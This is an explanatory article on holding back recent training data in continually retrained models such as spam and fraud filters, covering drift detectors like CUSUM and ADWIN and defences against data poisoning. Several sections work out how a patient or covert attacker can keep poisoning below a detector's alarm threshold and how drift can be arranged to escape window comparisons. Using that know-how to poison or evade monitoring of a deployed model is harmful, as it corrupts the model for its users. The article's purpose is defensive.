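# Quarantining recent training data when a continually trained model detects a distribution shift

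## What quarantining training data means and where it sits in the training loop

Many machine learning models, called continual learners, keep learning after release. The operator of a spam filter or a recommender feeds it new examples every day or every hour, and the model's behaviour changes as a result. Quarantining training data means storing some of the new examples outside the training set until a reviewer releases or rejects them. Operators have most reason to do this during a distribution shift, when incoming data no longer resemble earlier data.

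Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every night on user reports. Users press "spam" on junk that reached the inbox and "not spam" on good mail that landed in the junk folder. "Not spam" reports normally run at 10,000 a day, but one day there are 60,000, and the nightly run starts in a few hours. Spammers with thousands of accounts may be marking their own mail "not spam", which Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, says advanced spam groups regularly try on Gmail. Or a large shop may have redesigned its receipts, the filter sent them to junk, and customers are now moving them back. Training on false reports would let the spam through tomorrow, but ignoring genuine ones would keep sending people's receipts to junk.

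### The loop

The nightly run is one turn of a loop, which goes roughly like this.

1. Mail arrives and the current filter sorts it, before anyone has supplied the right answer.
2. Feedback follows. A user may press a button within a minute, next week or never. The wait between a prediction and learning the correct answer is the label delay.
3. A drift detector compares new data with old. It may watch the reports themselves or the filter's error rate, and it raises an alarm when the difference looks too large for chance. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay.
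4. Each example goes into the training set or into quarantine.
5. Reviewers, with or without automated tests to help them, release the held data or reject them.
6. The operator trains an updated filter, tests it and deploys it, often by way of a canary test, in which the new version serves a small share of traffic before it serves everyone.
7. The new filter sorts the next day's mail, and so affects which reports come in next.

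Quarantine changes only what the model learns from. The filter still had to sort every message whose report later ended up in the store.

Label delay complicates step 3. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for responding to drift in which any measure that needs correct answers, such as the error rate, lags by the length of the label delay. Checks on the inputs alone, such as whether a data field is stuck at one value, have no such lag. A broken feed can therefore set off an alarm while the error rate still looks healthy. The whole loop is also slower than "nightly" suggests. At the framework's default settings, with a label delay of 800 examples, a full adaptation finishes about 6,390 examples after the change, provided the detector fires reasonably soon, and the canary stages account for 3,700 of those.

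Those stages are an example of testing at step 6. The new model gets a fifth of the traffic first, then all of it, while the old model stays in reserve. Bursztein recommends comparing the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, and keeping a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content that any new version must get right before launch. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats a retrained model as a new model, which may need tests as rigorous as those before the original release. This testing happens after the model has learned from the data, whereas quarantine acts earlier, at step 4. Testing also catches only the faults it exercises. A model with a backdoor, a learned misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, can pass a golden dataset that lacks the trigger.

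Quarantine may have to cover the drift detector as well as the model. Sadeghian and colleagues keep visibly corrupt examples out of their detector's memory, because otherwise the corruption causes repeated alarms even after the operator has restored the old model. They also update the baseline for their input checks using only examples that pass those checks, so that the baseline doesn't gradually shift towards the fault the checks are meant to catch.

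### Updating one example at a time, or retraining on a buffer

How easily an operator can add a quarantine depends on how the model updates. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes two designs. With incremental updating, each new example adjusts the model as it arrives. With periodic retraining, examples collect in a buffer, and the operator retrains after a fixed interval or when performance drops below a threshold. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) adds that retraining can use the buffer alone, which gives an entirely new model, or merge the buffer with what the model learned before.

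Periodic retraining already holds data in a buffer, so the obvious place for a quarantine is between the buffer and the retraining step, where Laishram and Phoha put their poison filter. A model that updates on every example has no such buffer. By the time anyone doubts an example, it has already influenced the model, and its influence is mixed with that of every later example. The practical way to remove it is to go back to a saved version. Adding a quarantine to such a system requires a buffer, at least for suspect examples, and makes updates somewhat slower, although speed was the reason for the design.

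For security purposes, the NCSC treats a model as a continual learner whenever data collected during operation affect its behaviour. It warns that this is not always obvious, so operators may not realise they are running one.

### Why the cause of a shift matters

For a spam filter, the inputs X are messages and the correct answers Y are spam or not spam. The stream's joint distribution P(X, Y) splits into P(X), how often each kind of message appears, and P(Y | X), how likely a message of that kind is to be spam. Sadeghian and colleagues classify shifts by which part changes. If only P(X) changes, the mix of mail is new but the old rules still hold. If P(Y | X) changes, which is called concept drift, the same message now has a different correct answer, and the model should learn it. They also list label shift, a change in P(Y), which here is the overall share of spam. A faulty data feed changes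 the recorded inputs but not the mail itself, and "adapting to it is an error rather than a repair".

Data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model does, does not fit this scheme well. A false "not spam" report gives the wrong label to an ordinary spam message, so in the training data it looks just like a real change in P(Y | X).

Malice also doesn't determine whether a model should learn from shifted data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) concerns attackers who change the data that reach a deployed classifier to make it fail. Spammers cause a shift on purpose both when they reword their mail to slip past a filter and when they file false reports. The filter should learn from the reworded mail as fast as it can, but it should learn nothing from the false reports.

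The same work points out that such shifts depend on the deployed classifier, whereas most drift detection methods treat drift as independent of it. Honest users create this dependence too. They can mark mail as "not spam" only if the filter has sent it to junk, so a stricter filter on Monday produces more "not spam" reports on Tuesday even if the mail has not changed. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs influence the data it later trains on.

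All five causes could produce the same surge.

| Cause | What might have happened by Tuesday | Sensible use of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | A sale season brings far more newsletters, and the filter's usual share of mistakes grows with them | Learn as usual |
| Concept drift | Honest receipts now look like last year's phishing | Learn quickly |
| Faulty feed | An app update swaps the codes for the two buttons | Learn nothing until someone repairs the records |
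| Poisoning | One spammer's accounts vouch for his mail | Learn nothing |
| Feedback loop | Monday night's version was too strict | Correct for the filter's own part, or restore the earlier version |

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for image streams that chooses its response to a shift according to the cause. When its detector fires, a model that handles both images and text examines the most unusual pictures and names a likely cause. The system learns at full strength from new kinds of object. It learns less from corrupted pictures and keeps half of them out of the memory it rehearses from. After a false alarm, it changes nothing. On a test stream that mixed new classes, new visual styles and corruption, average accuracy rose from 80.5 to 82.1 percent, while final accuracy hardly moved (82.06 to 82.24 percent). Yuan and colleagues call the winning variant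 an "oracle", which normally means it was given the true cause. The result is therefore modest support for matching the response to the cause, and weaker support for being able to identify the cause. Corruption is also easier to recognize in pictures, where blur is visible, than in data such as spam reports, where a false report looks like a true one.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes for a group of security agencies, offers the rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be natural drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a fine reason to look harder at Tuesday's reports, but a poor way to decide whether they are an attack. The shop changed its receipts overnight without malicious intent, and Sadeghian and colleagues list abrupt change among the ordinary forms of concept drift. Attackers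 can also go slowly. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which malicious points gradually moved an anomaly detector's decision boundary.

### What else the operator could do

The simplest alternative is to throw the suspect reports away. Cheng and colleagues call this sanitizing and note that it necessarily reduces a model's ability to learn. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes a version for industrial inspection, where a filter rejects images far from the original training data and admits moderately altered ones. That makes sense on a production line, where an image far outside the normal range may well come from bad conditions. For an email filter, the largest change may be the one it most needs to learn, and nobody can check the reports once the operator has deleted them. IC3 nevertheless advises data consumers not to store suspicious data, which, read literally, rules out quarantine. NCSC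 is less strict, leaving the handling of filtered data to the application and expecting humans to review the data regularly.

A different approach admits all the data but trains the model so that each example has little influence. In what Cheng and colleagues call robustification, the learner tolerates poisoned data without having to identify it. Bursztein's advice to cap the number of examples each user can contribute is similar. Nobody has to judge any particular report. But a thousand accounts that submit one report each would stay under a per-user cap, and methods that smooth the data to weaken an attack reduce accuracy, as Cheng and colleagues concede.

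Freezing the model stops all learning, including from data that nobody doubts. A quarantine can hold back only the suspect data, so the model keeps learning from the rest. If the quarantine covers every new example, the model stops learning just as a frozen one does, but the data remain available for later.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the model after the damage has occurred. It also removes whatever the model had properly learned since that version, and it leaves the buffer unchanged. If Tuesday's false reports are still in the buffer, the model will learn them again in Wednesday's run, so rollback and quarantine are more often complements than alternatives. For much the same reason, Sadeghian and colleagues follow every rollback with a compulsory hold, during which the system may retrain only in an emergency.

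### Triggered and unconditional holds

A triggered hold starts only when a detector raises an alarm, while an unconditional hold applies a fixed waiting period to all new data.

The email provider could use either. With a triggered hold, reports flow into training every night until a day like Tuesday, so the filter stays current when nothing unusual is happening. However, the protection depends on the detector, and whatever arrived during the detection delay is already in the model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that data injected by attackers can cause a false alarm in a stable period, and that data injected during a real change can significantly slow adaptation to it. If an alarm starts a quarantine, a spammer may be able to stop the filter from learning even without being able to corrupt it.

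With an unconditional hold on every report of, say, a week, the filter is always at least a week out of date. IC3 recommends something similar for crowd-sourced sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text on a known schedule. An attacker can make bad edits just before a snapshot, too late for editors to undo them. Freezing edits long enough for review before releasing the snapshot would force the attacker to keep control of the text for longer. This doesn't depend on a detector firing, but someone still has to notice the bad edit during the wait, and IC3 admits that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers.

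### The choices in designing a hold

An operator first has to decide whether to hold single examples, whole sources or a time window. For a spam filter, that could mean holding only the reports that look odd, every report from accounts less than a month old, or everything since Tuesday morning. Holding single examples sets aside the least good data but relies on picking out the right ones. Holding a time window requires only a date, but it also holds many honest reports. Partial holds can also skew the data. If the operator holds all "not spam" reports and keeps training on "spam" reports, the filter will tend to grow stricter.

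A quarantine should cover some data from before the alarm. A detector needs to accumulate evidence before it fires, so the data just before an alarm already contain some of the change. Sadeghian and colleagues face a related problem in measuring how far a model's accuracy has fallen. They end the "before" period 200 examples earlier than the estimated start of the change, and they acknowledge that this fixed gap is too short where detection is very slow. In a quarantine, if the false reports began on Sunday and the alarm came on Tuesday, the provider has to remove Sunday's and Monday's reports from the training set and restore Saturday's filter.

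The hold can last a fixed time or depend on evidence. The framework of Sadeghian and colleagues uses both approaches, though its holds suspend all retraining rather than setting aside particular examples. After a rollback caused by corrupt inputs, the hold lasts until a long timer runs out or 200 consecutive examples are clean, and nothing overrides it. After a rollback caused by a poor new model, the timer is shorter, and retraining can resume early if the old model's accuracy has collapsed, as long as a minimum time has passed, enough labels have arrived and the inputs look sound.

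Finally, the operator has to decide in advance what happens to held data that reviewers never get to. Sadeghian and colleagues make their canary test fail closed. If the labels do not arrive in time, the system restores the old model instead of deploying the unverified one, and alerts a human. A quarantine that fails closed deletes unreviewed data at the deadline, so an attacker who floods the queue can get honest reports deleted. One that fails open releases the data into training at the deadline, so the spammer's reports still reach the filter a week later, unless something else has exposed them by then.

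## Theory of change detection: how fast an alarm comes and what it cannot tell

A triggered hold cannot start before its alarm. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how quickly an alarm can detect a change. They began with factories, where an inspector wants to stop the line before a machine that has slipped out of adjustment produces much scrap. The same results apply to continual training, with training examples in place of scrap. The results limit how quickly an alarm can come, depending on the size of the change and how many false alarms the operator will tolerate.

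### CUSUM

The classic detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the data follow one distribution, with density p₀, until some unknown moment, and another, p₁, afterwards. For each new value x the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

s = ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ).

This is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative when it is less probable. On average s is below zero before the change and above zero after it, so a running total of s drifts downwards, turns at the change and climbs. The evidence for a change is the height of the total above its lowest point so far, as *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook, explains. That height follows a short recursion:

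gₙ = max(0, gₙ₋₁ + sₙ), starting from g₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, a year of ordinary data would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a real change would have to cancel it before g could reach h.

Take the email provider's "not spam" reports, which run at 10,000 a day, and suppose that the daily count varies around that figure with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1,000. Let z be the day's count minus 10,000, divided by 1,000. For a rise of δ standard deviations the formula for s becomes δ(z − δ/2). Dropping the constant factor δ gives the usual working form:

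gₙ = max(0, gₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with k = δ/2.

The allowance k is half the shift the operator most wants to catch, so it is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A common threshold for that allowance is 5. At that threshold, the recent counts are about 148 times (e⁵) as probable if a change began on the best-fitting date as they are if nothing changed.

If spammers add 1,000 false reports a day, the average of z goes from 0 to 1, so g gains 0.5 a day on average, and without noise it would reach 5 on the tenth day. On ordinary days g loses 0.5 on average and stays near zero most of the time. With noise, the alarm comes after 10.38 days on average and a false alarm comes every 465 days on average, according to the run-length tables in *XCHART Statement*, from the documentation of the SAS statistics software. Those figures are for the two-sided version, which runs a second sum to catch falls.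 Watching only for rises halves the false alarms, to one every 931 days, and leaves the delay unchanged.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the same two figures and compares them with those of a simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The simpler rule takes 44 days to catch the same shift and gives false alarms more often, once every 370 days. Adding up small pieces of evidence therefore helps a lot when the change is small, but either rule catches a huge change, such as the 60,000 reports on Tuesday, the same day.

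The tables assume that the counts are independent and normal, with a known mean and spread. Real mail counts vary with weekends and sale seasons, so a provider would have to correct for those or accept more false alarms. At one false alarm per chart every 465 days, a provider that kept a chart for each of 1,000 large senders would get about two false alarms a day, and each would start a hold.

### The price of fewer false alarms

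At a threshold of 5, the average time to a false alarm is 465 days and the detection delay is 10.4 days. Raising the threshold to 6 increases these to 1,277 and 12.4 days, while lowering it to 4 reduces them to 168 and 8.4 days. Each extra unit of threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two days of delay.

This bargain is an instance of a general law. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, looked for the fastest detector among all those whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ. He measured speed by the average delay in the worst case, whatever the moment of the change and whatever data came before it. In the notation of Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, the smallest possible delay for large γ is approximately

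ln γ / D(p₁‖p₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of s after the change, or the average evidence from one changed example. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 1/2. Multiplying γ by e (about 2.72) therefore adds two days, which matches the table.

Lorden's result holds in the limit of rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure whatever false-alarm rate is allowed. So for independent data with known distributions, no other method can beat it by this measure. An operator who wants earlier alarms has to tolerate more false ones or measure something in which the change shows up more strongly.

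The provider doesn't know in advance what an attack will look like, so p₁ is a guess. *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation* (2026) studies a model that relates inputs to correct outputs, and estimates the new relation from a recent window of examples. The detection delay still approaches the classical limit as false alarms become rare. However, not knowing p₁ could still add noticeable delay at the settings people use. The method also needs the correct outputs, so any wait for labels adds to the delay.

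### What is already in the model when the alarm comes

If the alarm takes ten days and the filter retrains every night, nine nightly runs have already used false reports, and only the tenth day's batch can still be held back. A quarantine that begins at the alarm therefore misses most of the false reports, so it has to include earlier batches or be combined with a rollback of the model.

CUSUM also estimates how far back to go, because the most likely start of the change is the first observation after g was last zero. A worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that this estimate can be badly off. The mean of its 15 measurements rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. From there g runs 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, crossing the threshold of 5 at the twelfth. But g had by chance been slightly above zero since the second measurement, so the estimate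 puts the start there, six measurements too early.

An operator who relied on that estimate would quarantine six good examples. An estimate that is too late is more dangerous, because it leaves the earliest bad examples in the training set. This happens if g touches zero after the change has begun. Starting the quarantine somewhat before the estimated date protects against this, but it also holds back more good data.

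When new data are held for some days before training, an alarm raised within that time of a shift comes before the model trains on any of the shifted data. A detector with a short average delay may still often miss this deadline, so average delay is the wrong thing to minimize. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) counts an alarm as a success only if it comes within a fixed number of observations of the change, and constructs the rule with the highest average chance of success for a given limit on false alarms. It also gives an upper bound on any detector's success rate, so an operator could in principle find out whether a planned waiting period is too short for any detector to reliably catch the changes that matter.

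When the operator restarts the sum after dealing with an alarm, the cause may still be present. Restarting at half the threshold instead of zero is a simple precaution. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this shortens the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 observations, while the time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### Changes too small to add up

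The recursion subtracts the allowance of 0.5 every day. If spammers add 250 false reports a day, z averages 0.25, so the sum g loses 0.25 a day on average. It keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm requires a run of unusually high counts. At 500 a day, the rise and the allowance cancel, and g changes only with random variation in the counts. The delays in the table below come from *XCHART Statement* and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and are multiplied by the daily dose.

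| False reports a day | Shift in standard deviations | Average days to alarm | False reports filed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 139 | 35,000 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 38 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4 | 10,400 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4.0 | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 2.6 | 7,700 |

So the patient spammer files more than four times as many false reports as the hurried one before anyone looks. Whether 250 false reports a day would change how the filter classifies his mail depends on the filter and on how many honest reports concern the same kind of message.

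A smaller allowance catches him sooner. With k at 0.25 and the threshold at 10, the delay at 250 reports a day falls from 139 to 125 days, and false alarms become rarer, at one every 1,036 days. But a rise of 1,000 reports a day now takes 14 days to catch instead of 10. *Change Detection Algorithms* points out that any one CUSUM is optimal for only one size of change. Running several side by side covers more sizes but produces more false alarms.

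Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who uses the false-alarm limit γ to choose the size of his change. CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of γ against a fixed change, but against this attacker it can grow in proportion to γ itself. The detector is then useless, because it takes about as long to catch him as to raise a false alarm. Roughly, a daily rise of δ standard deviations adds up to δγ over γ days, while ordinary noise adds up to something like √γ, so a daily rise of around 1/√γ standard deviations stays hidden. With γ at 465 days, that is about 46 reports a day. The full proof covers attackers who shift the mean or variance of normally distributed data, or the mean of exponentially distributed data. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) treats signals that arrive continuously and also finds conditions under which the attacker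 can stay covert.

Such an attacker can do less each day, because he stays hidden by keeping each day's change tiny. Ramtin and colleagues account for this by measuring total damage as the delay multiplied by a damage rate that shrinks as the two distributions get closer. For a triggered hold, the main question is whether small doses achieve anything. If they do, a stricter limit on false alarms helps the attacker by giving him more time before an alarm.

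### ADWIN, e-detectors and conformal martingales

Unlike CUSUM, ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, does not require a description of normal data. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, typically a 1 for each of the model's errors and a 0 for each correct answer. After each new value, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a set bound, it discards the older part, and operators treat this as an alarm.

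For a window of n values cut in the middle, the bound is √((2/n) · ln(4n/δ)), where δ is the chance of a false cut that the operator accepts. With δ at 0.002, ADWIN can detect a change in the error rate of about 12 percentage points from a window of 2,000 examples, and about 4 points from a window of 20,000. Practical versions use a somewhat sharper bound and try fewer cuts. The window grows during quiet periods, which makes ADWIN more sensitive. Its proof assumes that the values are independent, and δ applies to each step separately, so false alarms can still accumulate over months of continuous monitoring.

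The e-detectors of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, come with a guarantee for the whole stream. One way to picture them is as a queue of gamblers. At each step a new gambler arrives with one dollar and starts betting that the data have just changed. While the data are normal, the bets are fair at best, so nobody can expect to end up with more than the dollar they came with, whatever rule decides when to stop. By time τ at most τ dollars have come in. If M is the gamblers' total wealth, this gives

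E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule, and that inequality is the definition of an e-detector. The operator raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Since M is then at least 1/α, the average time to a false alarm must be at least 1/α too. With α at 0.001 that is 1,000 observations, with no approximation for large samples.

The operator still has to describe normal data, but a loose description will do. Shin and colleagues monitor the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the team normally loses by at least a point on average. The alarm comes in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Their guarantee on false alarms doesn't require the observations to be independent or follow a single distribution, and it even allows an adversary to choose the moment of the change after seeing the data so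 far. Their bounds on delay need stronger assumptions, typically that the data after the change are independent of those before it, which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the stream.

Conformal test martingales need no description of normal data. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), each new example gets a p-value based on how unusual it is compared with earlier examples. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale is the capital of a single gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that this capital ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1 in 100. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) motivates this approach by the strong assumptions that CUSUM makes about the data before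 and after a change. Operators seldom know enough about the data to make those assumptions.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. Even a harmless weekly pattern in the mail violates it, so an alarm may be statistically correct but useless to the provider. Long periods without a change reduce the single gambler's capital, and if a change comes late, the gambler must win back the loss before the alarm can go off. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new gambler at every step.

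### What the detector measures

Running ADWIN on the model's errors requires knowing which answers were wrong. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019) raise this objection in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, drawing on experience at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud. ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, both take the model's loss as input, but the correct labels needed to compute it can take weeks to arrive. If labels arrive after three weeks and detection takes another ten days, the model will have trained on changed data for a month.

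Detectors that use only the inputs, or the model's scores for them, don't have to wait for labels, but they cannot detect some changes. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves this for any detector that works from a fixed summary of each example, when the examples are independent. If the summary has the same distribution before and after the change, the detector's output has the same distribution as it would without the change, so neither more data nor a better test on the same summary will help.

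Under pure concept drift, the correct labels change but the mail stays the same, so a detector that reads only the mail cannot do better than its false-alarm rate. The same is true when users file false reports about a kind of mail that was already in the stream. A detector that also sees labels can pick up both cases, but the spam filter's labels come from the users under suspicion. A wave of false "not spam" reports raises the measured error rate, so the filter seems to have got worse and to need retraining, which is what the spammer wants.

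A detector may also be too sensitive. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, observes that with enough data a test will detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 94.99 percent, which is too small to need action. His scheme raises an alarm only when the quality differs from its target by more than a preset tolerance. The scheme in *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) goes further, raising an alarm only when a shift has made the operator's current decision inadequate. This is sensible for deciding when to retrain but could be risky for deciding when to quarantine, because a spammer who gets one campaign past the filter may hardly affect its overall accuracy.

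### Drift that the comparison cancels out

Many detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out exactly which drifting streams escape these detectors. They construct such streams by mixing two kinds of data in proportions that change over time, with the changes arranged so that both windows in every comparison contain the same average mix. The two windows then have the same distribution, so the detector misses the drift whichever distance measure it uses to compare them.

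Which drift patterns escape detection depends on the detector's windows. Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss any mix that repeats with that length. With a fixed reference window, the mix has to repeat after the reference period and match its average. A growing reference is harder to evade, because the mix can vary only within the initial period. If the detector updates in chunks, any drift within a chunk goes undetected as long as the chunks have equal averages.

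Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, using sliding windows of 100 and a standard test for comparing distributions. On a repeating stream built to match the windows, the smallest p-value anywhere in the stream was about 0.27 or higher in nine runs out of ten, far too high to raise an alarm. This held for both the sliding reference and a fixed reference of 100 examples. Extending the fixed reference to 150 examples broke the match, and the p-value fell to practically zero. The theory predicted the outcome for all combinations but one.

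The result covers two-window detectors. Block-based detectors, which look for any kind of change inside a single window, are not vulnerable to this attack. Not every two-window design is vulnerable either, because when detectors with different windows are combined, a pattern has to fool all of them. By the same condition, an ideal ADWIN that tries every cut would miss no change in the average, although it tracks only the average of one number. Hinder and colleagues mention that error-based detectors have a different weakness, because they use model accuracy as a proxy for the data.

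For a provider worried about poisoning, this result is less alarming than it may sound, because all three window schemes require the pattern to be present from the start, including in the reference data. A stream that starts clean and is later poisoned contains a step, which the construction cannot hide. The danger is a reference window that was already poisoned. The result can also be useful, as Hinder and colleagues showed in a water network where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. They used a one-week window so that the weekly cycle cancelled out, and the detector mainly found the leak. It flagged weekends when they used a one-day window instead.

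### A sale and a fraud wave can look alike

Feedzai's system, SAMM, monitors the fraud scores that a model gives to card payments. Pinto and colleagues ran it on five real datasets with more than 22 million transactions in total. SAMM compares the scores from about the last half-day with those from the three days before, and raises an alarm when the difference is unusually large by past standards. Both windows move with the stream, so about three and a half days after a lasting change they contain only changed data. The alarm then stops even though the data have not returned to normal, so its stopping is not a reason to release held data.

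Pinto and colleagues describe two events that can both show up as drift before any labels exist. One is a sale on a popular item, which leads honest customers to suddenly buy in ways the model flags as suspicious. The other is a fraud attack. The model should be less strict during the sale, because it is blocking good customers, and stricter during the attack. A third possibility is a broken data field, which needs a software repair. Reacting to the alarm alone therefore has a good chance of making things worse.

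Song's argument also applies when comparing two possible causes of a change instead of the data before and after it. If the sale and the attack produce the same distribution of scores, every statistic computed from the scores behaves identically under both, so no threshold, window or amount of data will separate them. A stronger detector can detect the change sooner and more reliably, but it cannot identify the cause.

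Further information can separate the possible causes of an alarm if it differs between them. After each alarm, SAMM trains a second model to distinguish recent payments from earlier ones, and lists the features and transactions that set them apart. In the evaluation, Feedzai's experts received 100 of these reports, and Pinto and colleagues conclude that the system finds events the experts consider useful. The reports show a person where to look. A cluster of purchases of one product at one shop suggests a sale, but it could also be fraud, because people using stolen cards buy popular products too.

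On Tuesday, the email provider likewise knows that there are 50,000 extra reports, but the count doesn't show who sent them or why. The provider might find out by reading a sample of the messages or calling the shop.

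## Theory of waiting: what a delay protects against and what it costs

Suppose the email provider holds every report for a week before the nightly run can use it. Tonight's filter then depends only on reports at least a week old, so reports that spammers filed in the past seven days cannot have changed it. In general, if all data wait h days, poison inserted within the last h days cannot affect today's model, regardless of how much there is or what it looks like. This protection needs no detector, but the provider must keep held reports away from everything else that shapes the filter, such as a list of trusted senders.

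A triggered hold gives no such guarantee, because poisoned data that raises no alarm goes into training the night it arrives. CUSUM takes 139 days on average to catch the patient spammer who files 250 false reports a day, and by then he will have influenced about 138 nightly runs. An unconditional one-week hold would only reduce that to about 131.

Waiting only postpones the harm unless the provider learns more about the data during the hold or the hold outlasts the attack. A reviewer might read the messages, for example, or other evidence might expose the spammer's accounts. A spammer who needs this Friday's campaign to reach inboxes gains nothing if the filter isn't trained on his reports until the following Friday. But if he knows about the waiting period, he can file them a week earlier, so outlasting the attack works only against attackers who can't start early enough.

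### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, turn this idea into a threat model. Most theory limits how many examples an attacker can poison, often to 0.1 percent of the dataset or less. They object that someone who can post one bad page can usually post a thousand. They let the attacker insert and remove as many examples as he likes, and limit him in time instead, with two measures:

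- earliness = (time when data collection ends) − (date of the first poisoned example) + 1
- duration = (date of the last poisoned example) − (date of the first) + 1

If an attack runs from January to March and the operator trains on data up to the end of June, the attack has an earliness of six months and a duration of three months. A hold of h days protects every prediction against any attack with an earliness of h days or less.

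A delay depends on accurate dates. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot backdate data, so every poisoned example has a date from the period when the attacker was active. The attacker can still choose when to insert an example, and can make honest data look newer by blocking an upload and resubmitting it later. The assumption is reasonable for a spam filter whose own servers stamp each report on arrival. It is weaker for text scraped from the web, where the date may come from the page itself. The operator can instead use the date of first collection, which an attacker cannot move back, but an old, well-checked page then counts as new when the operator first finds it.

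### Outvoting the newest data

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, uses new data immediately but limits their influence. In its simplest form, the operator trains a new classifier each month on that month's data alone, keeps the latest 24 classifiers and predicts by majority vote, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Suppose there are two classes, spam and not spam, and an attack began six months ago. The six newest classifiers may have trained on poisoned data, so the proof assumes that all six vote for the wrong answer. The other 18 finished training before the attack. If they vote 13 to 5 for "spam", the worst possible total is 13 to 11, so "spam" still wins and the prediction is certified. If they vote 11 to 7, the total could be 11 to 13, so the prediction is not certified. If they vote 12 to 6, the total could be a 12 to 12 tie, so certification depends on the tie-breaking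 rule.

The theorem for bounded earliness says the same thing for any number of classes. With k classifiers and an attack that began at most τ months ago, the prediction y is safe if, for every other class y′,

older votes for y ≥ older votes for y′ + min(τ, k) + (1 if ties go to y′, otherwise 0),

where the older votes come from the classifiers trained before the last τ months. The operator can check this for each message from the votes alone. There is also a ceiling. Even if all 24 classifiers agree, an attack that began 13 months ago could have turned 13 of them, which is a majority.

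A limit on duration is harder to use because the operator has to check every point in the two years when a three-month attack could have started. If each classifier trains on n months of data instead of one, an attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 classifiers, so longer training periods weaken this guarantee.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from the 71 months between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 sections a headline came from. They tested on each month in roughly the second half of the period, using only classifiers trained on earlier months. The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, got 54.09 percent right. With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizable share of the predictions were correct and provably safe against attacks begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasting up to 6 to 9 months. The test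 included no poisoned headlines, but the certificates come from counting votes, so they cover all attacks within those limits, known or unknown.

Any defence that protects a prediction against unlimited poison from the last τ months, including a plain hold, also slows learning. If no data from the past six months could have changed an answer, then no legitimate data from those months could have changed it either. Suppose all 24 classifiers send the shop's receipts to junk, and the receipts then change so that they no longer resemble phishing. It takes about a year for enough new classifiers to accumulate to outvote the old ones.

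How much this matters depends on how fast the right answers change. In the headline test, Wang and Feizi found that training a single classifier on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month barely lowered its overall accuracy, from 54.09 to 53.15 percent. But its accuracy fell from 59 to 26 percent on world news and rose from 52 to 62 percent on travel. An operator who chose a waiting period from the overall accuracy would choose badly for both sections.

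### Dragging a model a little at a time

An attacker willing to poison a stream for years can exceed any limit on how early an attack starts or how long it lasts. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how much weight the model gives the attacker's data relative to everyone else's. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out exactly for a very simple model.

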